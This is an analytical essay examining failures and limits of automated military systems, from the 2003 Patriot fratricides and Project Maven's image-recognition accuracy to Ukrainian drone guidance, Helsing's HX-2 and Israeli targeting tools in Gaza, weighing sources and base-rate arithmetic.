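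Hawley describes a different sequence. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The Patriot missile's own seeker searched for a target and found only the F/A-18.

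These accounts differ on whether the command post ordered a launch, and the published evidence does not settle it. Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, but Hawley's phantom track would. If interference or a shared software flaw misled both batteries, the second report did little to confirm the first. Hawley's version also clearly involves an interaction, since standby was a sensible precaution and "ready" was an ordinary order, but in automatic mode that order amounted to permission to fire.

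### Why the Tornado looked like a missile

Central Command blamed the Tornado's misidentification on a failure of its IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the equipment had failed but listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's rules, procedures and crew. Those five help explain why the IFF failure was enough to get the jet shot down, killing two men.

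The classification rules were too broad. Programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent happened to fit. (Bode and Watts describe the algorithm as "trained on a data set", but the British summary refers to criteria programmed into the computer.) The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. With tighter criteria, however, the system may miss a real missile that flies a little slower or at a different angle than expected.

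The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado's IFF had answered a single query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show, so the crew could check their switches, find them correctly set and still not know that the IFF had failed. The battery could send queries in the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, though a power failure might have disabled both modes on the aircraft. More generally, the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in Iraq and in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

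The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had had a wider picture of the air traffic. Better equipment would have been only a limited help, since Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes were a long way from sharing and matching their tracks reliably, as the Defense Science Board found.

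Finally, the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats and spent little time learning to recognise false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory blamed "automation bias" among the Patriot crews. The term does not quite fit the Tornado shootdown, because the crew that fired had almost no evidence against the symbol on their screen. Their training led them to fire before they could get such evidence.

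Hawley also calls the shootdowns "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, but by Perrow's standard they look more like preventable accidents, because experts already knew that the IFF was unreliable and that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Hawley says he had also warned the Army about automatic mode.

| Question | Tornado | F/A-18, on Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | A symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, with no IFF reply | A track labelled as a ballistic missile |
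| What did the output depend on? | Broad criteria, the jet's IFF, the codes loaded at the battery and a radio relay | A radar free of interference; the launch also depended on the mode and the launchers' status |
| What had changed since testing? | Heavy friendly air traffic, and communications equipment that had not arrived | Launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode |
| What could they have checked in time? | The same track again, a little later | The mode, before ordering the launchers to ready |
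| Who else knew? | The planners who had published the jet's return route | Presumably the battery crews, who could see their own mode |

### Why most alarms can be false

Even with better rules and links, Patriot crews would have had the same trouble as the analyst in the quiet district, because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles. Suppose a battery tracks 4,000 friendly aircraft for each hostile object. Suppose, for illustration, that the system detects 99 per cent of hostile objects and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. For each hostile object, it raises 0.99 true alarms and 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 false ones, so only about 20 per cent of its alarms (0.99 out of 4.99) are correct.

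The figure of 4,000 comes from the Defense Science Board, which compared some 41,000 coalition sorties with nine engagements of ballistic missiles. This is not quite the ratio of aircraft tracked to hostile objects, because both numbers are too low. One sortie could cross the view of several radars, and the board thought that the 60 or so batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports another six missiles that came down where Patriot had no need to fire, and *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report that documented 23 Iraqi launches. Dividing the sorties by 23 gives about 1,800 to 1.

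| Friendly aircraft per hostile object | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a massed missile attack) | 0.001 | 0.99 | 99.9% |
| 1,800 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 35% |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.99 | 20% |

An operator could reasonably trust the symbol on the screen without question in the first row, but doing so in the last row would be reckless. The ratio also varies by category. Neither the British nor the American official summary mentions an Iraqi anti-radiation missile in flight. If Iraq fired none, then however good the detector was, every alarm for such a missile was false, including the one that led a Patriot battery to shoot down the Tornado.

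The Army's record was better than the illustration. US batteries fired on 11 tracks, of which nine were Iraqi missiles and two led to the loss of friendly jets. Either the real false alarm rate was lower than 0.1 per cent or the crews rejected most of the false alarms. Even so, two errors in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, meant that 18 per cent of the engagements were fratricides.

When friendly objects outnumber hostile ones by 4,000 to 1, a system that catches 99 per cent of hostile objects would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 36,000 for nine out of ten of its alarms to be correct. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was that low, testers would have to run about 109,000 friendly tracks without a false alarm, more than twice the number of coalition sorties in the war.

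A second, independent check is an easier way to raise the share of alarms that are correct. If the four false alarms in the example all came from aircraft whose IFF the system had not yet queried, and 95 per cent of friendly aircraft answered correctly, querying them would cut the false alarms to 0.2, and 83 per cent of alarms would be correct. Most of that benefit disappears if the IFF is as unreliable as it was in Iraq.

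### Why supervising a machine takes more expertise

According to Hawley, the US Army cut training after 1991 and put less experienced people in Patriot crews, on the assumption that a machine that does more of the work needs a less skilled crew. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained what was wrong with this assumption years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operators to watch for trouble and take over when it came.

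Operators need skills to take over, and those skills fade without practice. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than normal. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. The Patriot crew had about a minute. Monitoring is also hard, because even a motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it.

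Designers often hand a decision to a computer because it can weigh more factors faster than a person can. Nobody can then check its reasoning in real time, so the operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

When Major General Michael Vane, the head of Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory for help in 2004, he described the Patriot crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The crews had learned drills by rote, which the Army's own board of inquiry criticised. Such drills teach operators how to respond when the system reports an anti-radiation missile, but not when to doubt the report. Hawley argues that if operators cannot doubt an automated system, it is fully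 automated in practice, even if the manual provides for human control.

A crew could have the expertise Hawley has in mind without knowing Patriot's code, which ran to more than 3.5 million lines. On the night the Tornado was lost, a crew needed to know that the missile criteria were broad, that friendly aircraft often failed to answer IFF queries and that a track could change category within seconds. Technical specialists knew at least some of this, and a crew could have learned it in an afternoon. Learning to recognise the situation under pressure would take much longer. He cites research showing that operators of such complex systems need several years of full-time work just to become competent.

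Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he says he predicted the problems in a paper he wrote in 1992. He and his colleagues did not publish a version of it until 2005. The Defense Science Board independently agreed that operators needed more control and that training them to trust the system had prepared them poorly for Iraq. But none of these inquiries compared expert and novice crews on the same tracks, so it is unknown how many errors better training would prevent.

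Hawley wants much more expert crews, yet he also says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If people are that bad at supervising, there is a limit to what training can fix, and designers have to give operators an easier task. Hawley complains that the Pentagon fixes requirements early and tests with real operators late, when little time or money remains for a redesign. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, also uses the Patriot shootdowns to argue that flawed software development and procurement contribute to military accidents.

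### Whether air defence made thin control normal

Since 2014, diplomats at the United Nations have debated how much control people should keep over autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control". Bode and Watts argue that armed forces had already set a lower standard in practice. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied several shootdowns, including those by the *Vincennes* and Patriot. Over decades, they argue, each upgrade automated a little more of the work, until the operator's role was "minimal" yet "impossibly complex". Because states regarded these systems as uncontroversial, hardly anyone asked whether the operator could still make a real decision.

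For control to be meaningful, they say, an operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. They had little training in false alarms, poor links to other units and a habit of trusting the system. Hawley, an insider, offers some support for this view. He writes that officials were satisfied that a system was under positive human control even if this meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

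The evidence for a shared international norm is thinner. Bode and Watts infer the norm from what militaries do, but their case studies are all failures, so they cannot show how often operators overrule a wrong classification. They also say that US law has required an "affirmative human decision" in systems such as Patriot since 1987. The passage Hawley quotes from that law covers strategic defences against missiles early in their flight, so it probably did not apply to Patriot. After the second shootdown, American commanders took away the batteries' authority to fire, so they did not treat such limited human control as acceptable. The Patriot history fits well with the more modest claim that militaries let the operator's role shrink without openly deciding to.

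### Is there time for anything slower?

Defenders of automatic fire reply that a ballistic missile attack leaves too little time for deliberation. Hawley accepts this for a massed attack, in which people who insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board also thought that heavy missile attacks would need a largely automatic system. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, suggest that milder forms of human control might be enough for some defensive systems.

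This argument is persuasive for massed attacks. When many enemy missiles are in the air, automatic fire is necessary, and the high base rate of real threats means that most alarms are true. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while many friendly aircraft were flying.

The reply is much weaker for the Tornado. The Patriot crew had a minute, and the RAF board believed that waiting would probably have revealed the mistake. Waiting was risky because a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar and killed people near it. But a crew that knew how rare such missiles were in Iraq might have accepted that risk for a few more seconds. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right, the tactical director gave an order without knowing or remembering the setting that determined its effect, and a clearer control would have taken no longer to use.

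A single ballistic missile in a crowded sky is still hard to handle, because the crew has little time and most alarms may be false. Bainbridge held that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An army under missile attack can't easily give up its missile defence, but it can do much of the thinking beforehand. Officers can narrow the criteria for identifying missiles to fit the enemy's actual weapons, and they can plan return routes around the batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft for this reason.

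### What changed afterwards

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this "took Patriot out of the fight", since permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so his concern was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

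Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that the Army later replaced the standby workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that better identifies and classifies tracks. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every kind of IFF failure. With such a warning, the crew could have used existing procedures for flying without IFF.

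Training changed less. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team also tried a course built around difficult cases and reported good results, but the Army bought some of the equipment and changed little about the teaching. By 2017, courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that in tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the kinds of mistakes they had made in Iraq, especially when events departed from the script.

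## Image recognition in Project Maven and on drones in Ukraine

Programmers had written out Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles, so the RAF board could examine them and judge them too broad. An image-recognition model has no written criteria, and even its developers cannot look up what makes it label an object a tank. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to run such models on drone video, because American forces were recording far more than analysts could watch. Ukrainian companies now fit smaller models to drones that steer themselves over the last stretch to a target.

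### From pixels to a score

A digital picture is a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The model multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers. Early layers respond to edges and patches, and later ones to arrangements of them, such as a turret on a hull. In training, an algorithm runs the model on pictures people have labelled and adjusts the multipliers so that the correct label scores higher. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) compares training to a one-year-old who calls every truck a car and learns finer distinctions from more examples.

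Suppose the model gives a picture raw scores of 4.0 for "tank", 1.5 for "truck" and 0.5 for "nothing of interest". A common last step raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, and divides each result by their total. This gives 0.90 for "tank", 0.07 for "truck" and 0.03 for "nothing of interest". If 0.90 is above the threshold the developers set, the software draws a box and prints 0.90 beside it.

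The 0.90 measures only how far "tank" came out ahead of the other labels, although it looks like a probability of being right because the three numbers add up to one. The model has to fit a snow-covered haystack to one of the same three labels even though nothing like it was in the training data, and "tank" may well get 0.90. Training can make this worse, because the algorithm keeps raising the score of the correct label even on pictures that the model already gets right.

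To turn the score into a probability, developers have to calibrate it. Testers gather 1,000 boxes with "tank" scores near 0.90 and count how many contain tanks. If only 680 do, the developers can correct the scores, for instance by dividing the raw scores by a constant before the last step. Dividing by 2 changes the example to 0.68, 0.20 and 0.12. The label is still "tank", but its score now matches the share of tanks the testers found. Over a snowfield, though, only 30% of boxes marked 0.68 might contain tanks. If the model misses a tank, it produces no box or score for the analyst to question.

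### What changes between the test and the field

Almost anything that changes the picture can cause distribution shift. Terrain matters because a model learns the background along with the object. *Project Maven*, a history by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, describes models that were right 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines. The review *Point, click, destroy* (2026) explains that people in the Philippines walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

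Snow covers outlines and fog lowers contrast. A thermal camera records heat instead of colour, so a vehicle that has just stopped looks different from one that has been parked for a while. The camera's height changes how many pixels an object takes up in the image. If each pixel covers 10 centimetres of ground, a seven-metre tank is 70 pixels long, but if each covers 50 centimetres, it is 14. Manson told The Wire China in a 2026 interview that a drop of ocean spray on the lens can interrupt tracking on a vessel with a single camera.

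The objects that models must recognise also change. In Ukraine, Maven's models could not tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, so they could not be used to judge whether a strike had succeeded. Both armies there also use camouflage and decoys. These changes are harder to deal with than snow, because an enemy who learns what a model recognises can deliberately alter how its equipment looks. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar, reports that recognition software can identify decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys among the main obstacles to recognition. It gives no detection rates for decoys, so the evidence that they hinder the software seems stronger than the evidence that the software can identify them.

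A single test average hides all of this. Take a tool that is right 80 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent of the time in snow:

| | Clear pictures | Snow pictures | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75% |
| Winter operation | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40% |

The model is the same in both rows, and the brochure still gives 75 per cent. The operator needs the separate figures, as with the tool that worked better by day than at night, and could then use them with a weather forecast to work out the 40 per cent.

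Even separate figures for each condition help only if the testers thought of that condition in advance. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways, while AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. They argue that one successful field demonstration, which can earn a conventional system a high readiness rating, reveals little about a model's weak points.

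### Project Maven's accuracy figures

In 2024, Bloomberg published the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts. Analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used Maven to help Ukraine find Russian targets, identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time. Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in bad conditions. The test used various types of imaging data, according to The Kyiv Independent.

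Little else about the test is public. It is not known how many pictures were used, whether the analysts and the model saw the same ones, how long the analysts had, or whether a box around an empty field counted as an error. The model's 60 per cent score also depends on the mix of pictures. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time in good conditions and 30 per cent in bad ones will score 60 per cent if three quarters of the pictures were taken in good conditions. The analysts' score is still valuable, since Manson says the Maven team struggled to judge its models partly because it had no human baseline.

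"Accuracy" can mean the share of real objects a model finds or the share of its detections that are correct, which may explain why reports about Maven's early days seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays an accuracy figure of about 80 per cent a week after combat trials began. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both could be true. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles and people, and the model labels 80 correctly but also draws 100 boxes around bushes, shadows and clouds (early versions labelled clouds as flying school buses). It would have found 80 per cent of the real objects, but about 56 per cent of its boxes would be wrong.

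Incorrect detections can matter more to an analyst than missed objects. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, if ten tanks are spread over 20 square kilometres and the model finds six of them, the analyst gets six correct detections and 200 incorrect ones.

Maven's defenders answer that the model only has to point out objects, which a person then checks. The model can also be much faster than a person. An analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike. Maven found the man in the same video in under a second. A tool that is wrong more often than a person can still be worth having if it covers ground that nobody would otherwise look at. But this defence depends on the person checking properly. Kraus quotes an officer who described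 rapidly agreeing with the model: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Checking at that pace would be reasonable only if nearly all the model's boxes were right that day.

Retraining partly corrected for the shift. When Russia invaded in 2022, the models' scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, their suppliers retrained the models on them, and the scores began to recover. But a single model might need 10,000 correctly labelled pictures. Labelling is dull work, and some early military volunteers wrote expletives on the images. Manson notes that an unadapted model would do most harm in the opening days of a war, so an army needs those pictures before the war starts.

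The percentages are out of date, because the suppliers have since retrained and replaced the models many times. Newer public figures are scarce. Manson's 2026 book mostly gives numbers from earlier years, and the interviews and reviews that repeat them all rely on the same reporting. The US military has since gathered a huge number of pictures of Chinese ships and shown its top general a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy at sea was still lower than anyone would want, but she gave no number.

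### Drones that finish the flight themselves

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Bondar's interviewees said that low-cost FPV missions succeed about 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 per cent. The video can lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres. Hills block the radio signal, and jammers, sometimes including Ukraine's own, drown it out.

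"Last-mile" guidance takes over at the end of the flight, after the pilot finds the target and flips a switch. On a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps updating the target's outline. The software has to keep tracking the same patch of the image as the drone closes in, and it can fail by drifting to something else. It doesn't have to distinguish a tank from a tractor, because the pilot has already decided what the object is.

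How well automatic lock-on works depends on the combination of camera, weather and jamming. Russian forces protect valuable equipment with jammers that cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away, the average in combat according to CSIS, can fly through the jamming without its pilot. If mist cut the camera's lock-on range to 250 metres, the pilot could still fly closer and lock on where there was no jamming. But a 300-metre jammer would cut the pilot's connection 50 metres before the drone could lock on. The drone could therefore pass separate tests in mist and against jamming, yet fail when it faced both together.

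The Fourth Law's module, including its camera and a small computer board, costs $50 to $100, and cheap chips can run only small models. Developers train these models on small datasets and update them often as the enemy adapts, so two drones that look identical may behave differently. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, sells a recognition module the size of a bar of soap, but integrating it can take from several weeks to a month, with manual adjustments for each new drone.

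Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures are estimates, and some of the interviewees sell the equipment. Nobody flew matched drones with and without guidance against the same targets. The benefit also depends on the pilot. The reported increase is at least 3.5-fold, but a pilot who already succeeds 30 to 50 per cent of the time would improve by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.7. Bondar also reports that crews now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This isn't separate evidence, because a 12 per cent success rate already implies about eight drones per hit, and a 75 per cent rate implies fewer than two.

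A strike counts as successful here if the drone lands within what the operators call a "reasonable" radius. It will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armour is thin.

In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an AI drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard describes what exists now as "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and guidance at the end of the flight. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition has not succeeded on the US drones described in the book, partly because the software is difficult to fit to many different drones. This is consistent with the Ukrainian gains, because following a target that a pilot has chosen is easier than finding one.

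### Helsing's HX-2 in trials and at the front

The HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, is the clearest public example of a gap between trials and combat. Its software can pick out a target by itself, and once the pilot confirms the choice, the drone attacks without further help.

Helsing (2026) reported hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces, said that Helsing's HX-2 and a rival drone, Stark's Virtus, had achieved hit rates above 90 per cent in trials, according to DroneXL (2025).

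The HX-2 drone reached its target in five of 14 missions (36 per cent) at the front in Ukraine, according to internal German defence ministry information reported by Politico and reprinted in ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026). According to the same information, most failures resulted from technical problems, including unstable video and limits in acquiring targets, rather than from Russian countermeasures. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which summarises a German newspaper's report on the same missions, adds that rigid touch controls forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

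Bloomberg had already reported other faults in January 2026. According to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*, an internal German military presentation said that some HX-2s had failed to take off and that some lacked the components for final guidance, mid-flight navigation and finding targets by camera. A pilot with a drone without those components did not have the system that had done well in trials. Bloomberg's sources also said, according to RBC-Ukraine, that jamming had repeatedly cut the link to the operator. If so, the "technical problems" are hard to separate from Russian countermeasures, because jamming can make video unstable.

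Helsing disputes much of this. It said it did not know of the presentation, which Kyiv Post reports the German defence ministry's leadership had not reviewed or approved. Helsing denied that Ukraine was holding off on orders and said the unit that tested the drone wanted more than 1,000 more. It also said that 14 missions were too few to support a conclusion and that lower hit rates in combat are not unusual.

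Fourteen missions are too few to tell a true success rate of 25 per cent from one of 50 per cent, but they are enough to show that those missions did not go like the trials. If the drone had a 90 per cent chance of success on each flight, independently of the others, the chance of five or fewer successes would be below one in 100,000.

Much of the gap may arise because the two sides counted different things. German live-fire trials in November 2026, which both the HX-2 and the Virtus passed, concentrated on the final approach and the warhead, according to Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*. The procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rates. A mission at the front starts much earlier, with the launch. Suppose that 85 per cent of drones launch properly, 70 per cent of those keep a usable link,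 75 per cent of those find their way through the weather, and 90 per cent of those hit the target. The overall success rate is then 0.85 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 40 per cent, even though the final approach works as well as it did in the trial.

DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) shows several of these stages going wrong on one flight near Pokrovsk. The crew had picked a day with a good forecast. The drone had a problem connecting to its ground station, and then its motor did not start at first. After takeoff, the sky clouded over, the pilot had trouble navigating, and the crew aborted the mission. On the next deployment the drone hit a truck, which the crew credited to better weather.

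More recent reports are more favourable. Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade put their success rate at about 80 per cent, according to Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, but they were speaking in a video by a Ukrainian state-owned outlet. Helsing told Janes that the HX-2 had achieved a "100% strike rate" in three weeks of European trials in autumn 2026, with satellite navigation jammed and some targets moving (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). An industry source told Janes that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. If that is right, the sample is no longer too small to judge the drone, and a hit rate from those missions, broken down by weather and software version, would be more useful than another trial.

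| Question | Maven in Ukraine, 2022 | HX-2 at the front |
|---|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | Labelled objects on satellite or drone pictures | Live video, sometimes unstable, with a target picked out by the software |
| What did the output depend on? | The training pictures, their labels and the camera | The motor, the link, the camera, the weather and which components were on board |
| What had changed since testing? | Snow, Russian tanks and wrecks | Jamming and cloud |
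| What could they have checked in time? | The picture itself | The forecast before launch, and the target while the video lasted |
| Who else knew? | The Maven team, which knew where its training pictures came from | Helsing's engineers, and German officials who had the mission data |

### What a pilot learns from a hit or a miss

A drone pilot often sees the result of a strike sooner than a Maven analyst does. When the drone hits, the pilot knows that the motor, link, camera and guidance all worked on that flight. But a strike on a decoy looks much like a strike on a real gun. An HX-2 pilot with the call sign Black told DW that the drone still cannot detect whether a target has already been destroyed. Maven's models had the same weakness with wrecked tanks. A hit on a wreck would raise the drone's hit rate without achieving anything.

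A miss is harder to interpret. The video may stop because of a jammer, a hill or a failed transmitter, and the drone's own records are usually lost when it crashes. If the picture freezes after the lock, the pilot may not know whether the drone hit its target. The crew near Pokrovsk knew about the truck because a reconnaissance drone had filmed it. Targets that the software never picked out don't appear in any count of hits and misses.

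Some equipment helps pilots narrow down why a flight failed. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, shows the pilot the strength of the radio signal and how far it is above the noise. A reading near zero means heavy jamming, so the pilot can at least tell a jammed flight from one that failed without jamming. A crew that recorded this reading, the weather and the software version for every flight would soon have separate hit rates for different conditions, which a single advertised rate does not show.

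The makers need those records as much as the crews do, because only the makers can change the software. Black's crew has a support chat with Helsing. Oleksandr Karpyuk, the senior sergeant of the crew's unit, said that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did poorly at first. The company responded to the soldiers' reports, and the HF-1 has since hit more than half of its targets around Pokrovsk.

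## Israel's target-selection and civilian-presence tools in Gaza

Maven's models and the HX-2 label objects from pictures of them. Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza have used software that works largely from records, such as who phones whom, which address goes with which phone and how many phones a tower can detect. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with an intense bombing campaign in Gaza, and its officers used software to find targets and estimate how many civilians were near them.

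### Four tools and two accounts of them

| Tool | What it reportedly takes in | What it reportedly puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) | Phone calls, phone signals, satellite images and other intelligence | Buildings and other structures that may be military targets |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and examples of known militants | A rating from 1 to 100 of how likely each person is to be a militant |
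| "Where's Daddy?" | A list of marked people and the locations of their phones | An alert when a marked person seems to have come home |
| Phone-data tool | Phone and Wi-Fi activity in 620 sectors of Gaza, compared with prewar levels | The share of residents still in each sector |

Most of the public detail about Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine based on the accounts of six anonymous intelligence officers. The fullest account of the phone-data tool is Kingsley's New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), which draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous. Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed all four tools using press reports, Israeli officers' own publications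 and data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. No outsider has examined the software. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), a review for the University of Southern Denmark, that without privileged access it is hard to establish what part such a tool played in any one strike.

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) rejects much of the reporting in a statement last updated in October 2026. It says that Gospel and Lavender only help analysts cross-reference intelligence they already hold. It calls Lavender a database and denies that it is a list of people the military may attack. Under IDF procedures, an analyst must examine each suggestion independently, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The statement does not discuss "Where's Daddy?" or the phone-data tool.

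These accounts are easier to reconcile than they look because, as *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott 2024) suggests, the military describes what it designed the tools to do, while the anonymous officers describe how people used them during the first weeks of the war. Kingsley found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The military may be describing its policy accurately, but a written procedure is weak evidence of what a hurried unit did.

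### How a record stands in for a fact

Under the law of war, an army may attack members of an organised armed group and people taking a direct part in hostilities. Software cannot detect membership directly, so it uses a proxy measure, an observable feature that tends to go with membership. In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, head of the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, described a "target machine" much like Lavender. His examples of suspicious features included sharing a chat group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

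A proxy is useful only while it tracks the fact it stands for, and war can change that relationship. In peacetime, perhaps few people with nothing to hide change both phone and address several times a year, but after weeks of bombing, a family may have fled twice and borrowed a cousin's phone. Nobody has published Lavender's actual list of features, but if it includes such changes, displacement could have made civilians look more like militants. This is another example of distribution shift, here in people's habits rather than the terrain.

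In a 2023 lecture, an officer from Unit 8200 described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes to be Lavender or a closely related system. The tool uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers give an algorithm the records of people they believe to be militants, along with the records of a much larger population that nobody has classified. The algorithm looks for features that are more common among the believed militants, then scores everyone else by how closely they match. The training data contains no group of confirmed civilians, so the developers have no ready-made way to count false alarms.

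The labels used to train Lavender may also have been wrong. A source who worked with the team that trained the system told +972 Magazine that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A rescue worker's pattern of calls would then count as a sign of militancy. According to the magazine's sources, the people Lavender marked as militants sometimes included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

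### What a ten per cent error rate covers

According to +972 Magazine, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90 per cent of the results correct, and the army then let officers adopt the system's lists without looking at the evidence behind each name. At its peak, the list named 37,000 people. The military denies that such a kill list exists.

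An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly listed, but the sample leaves a fairly wide margin around that number. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true error rate at that moment was probably between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

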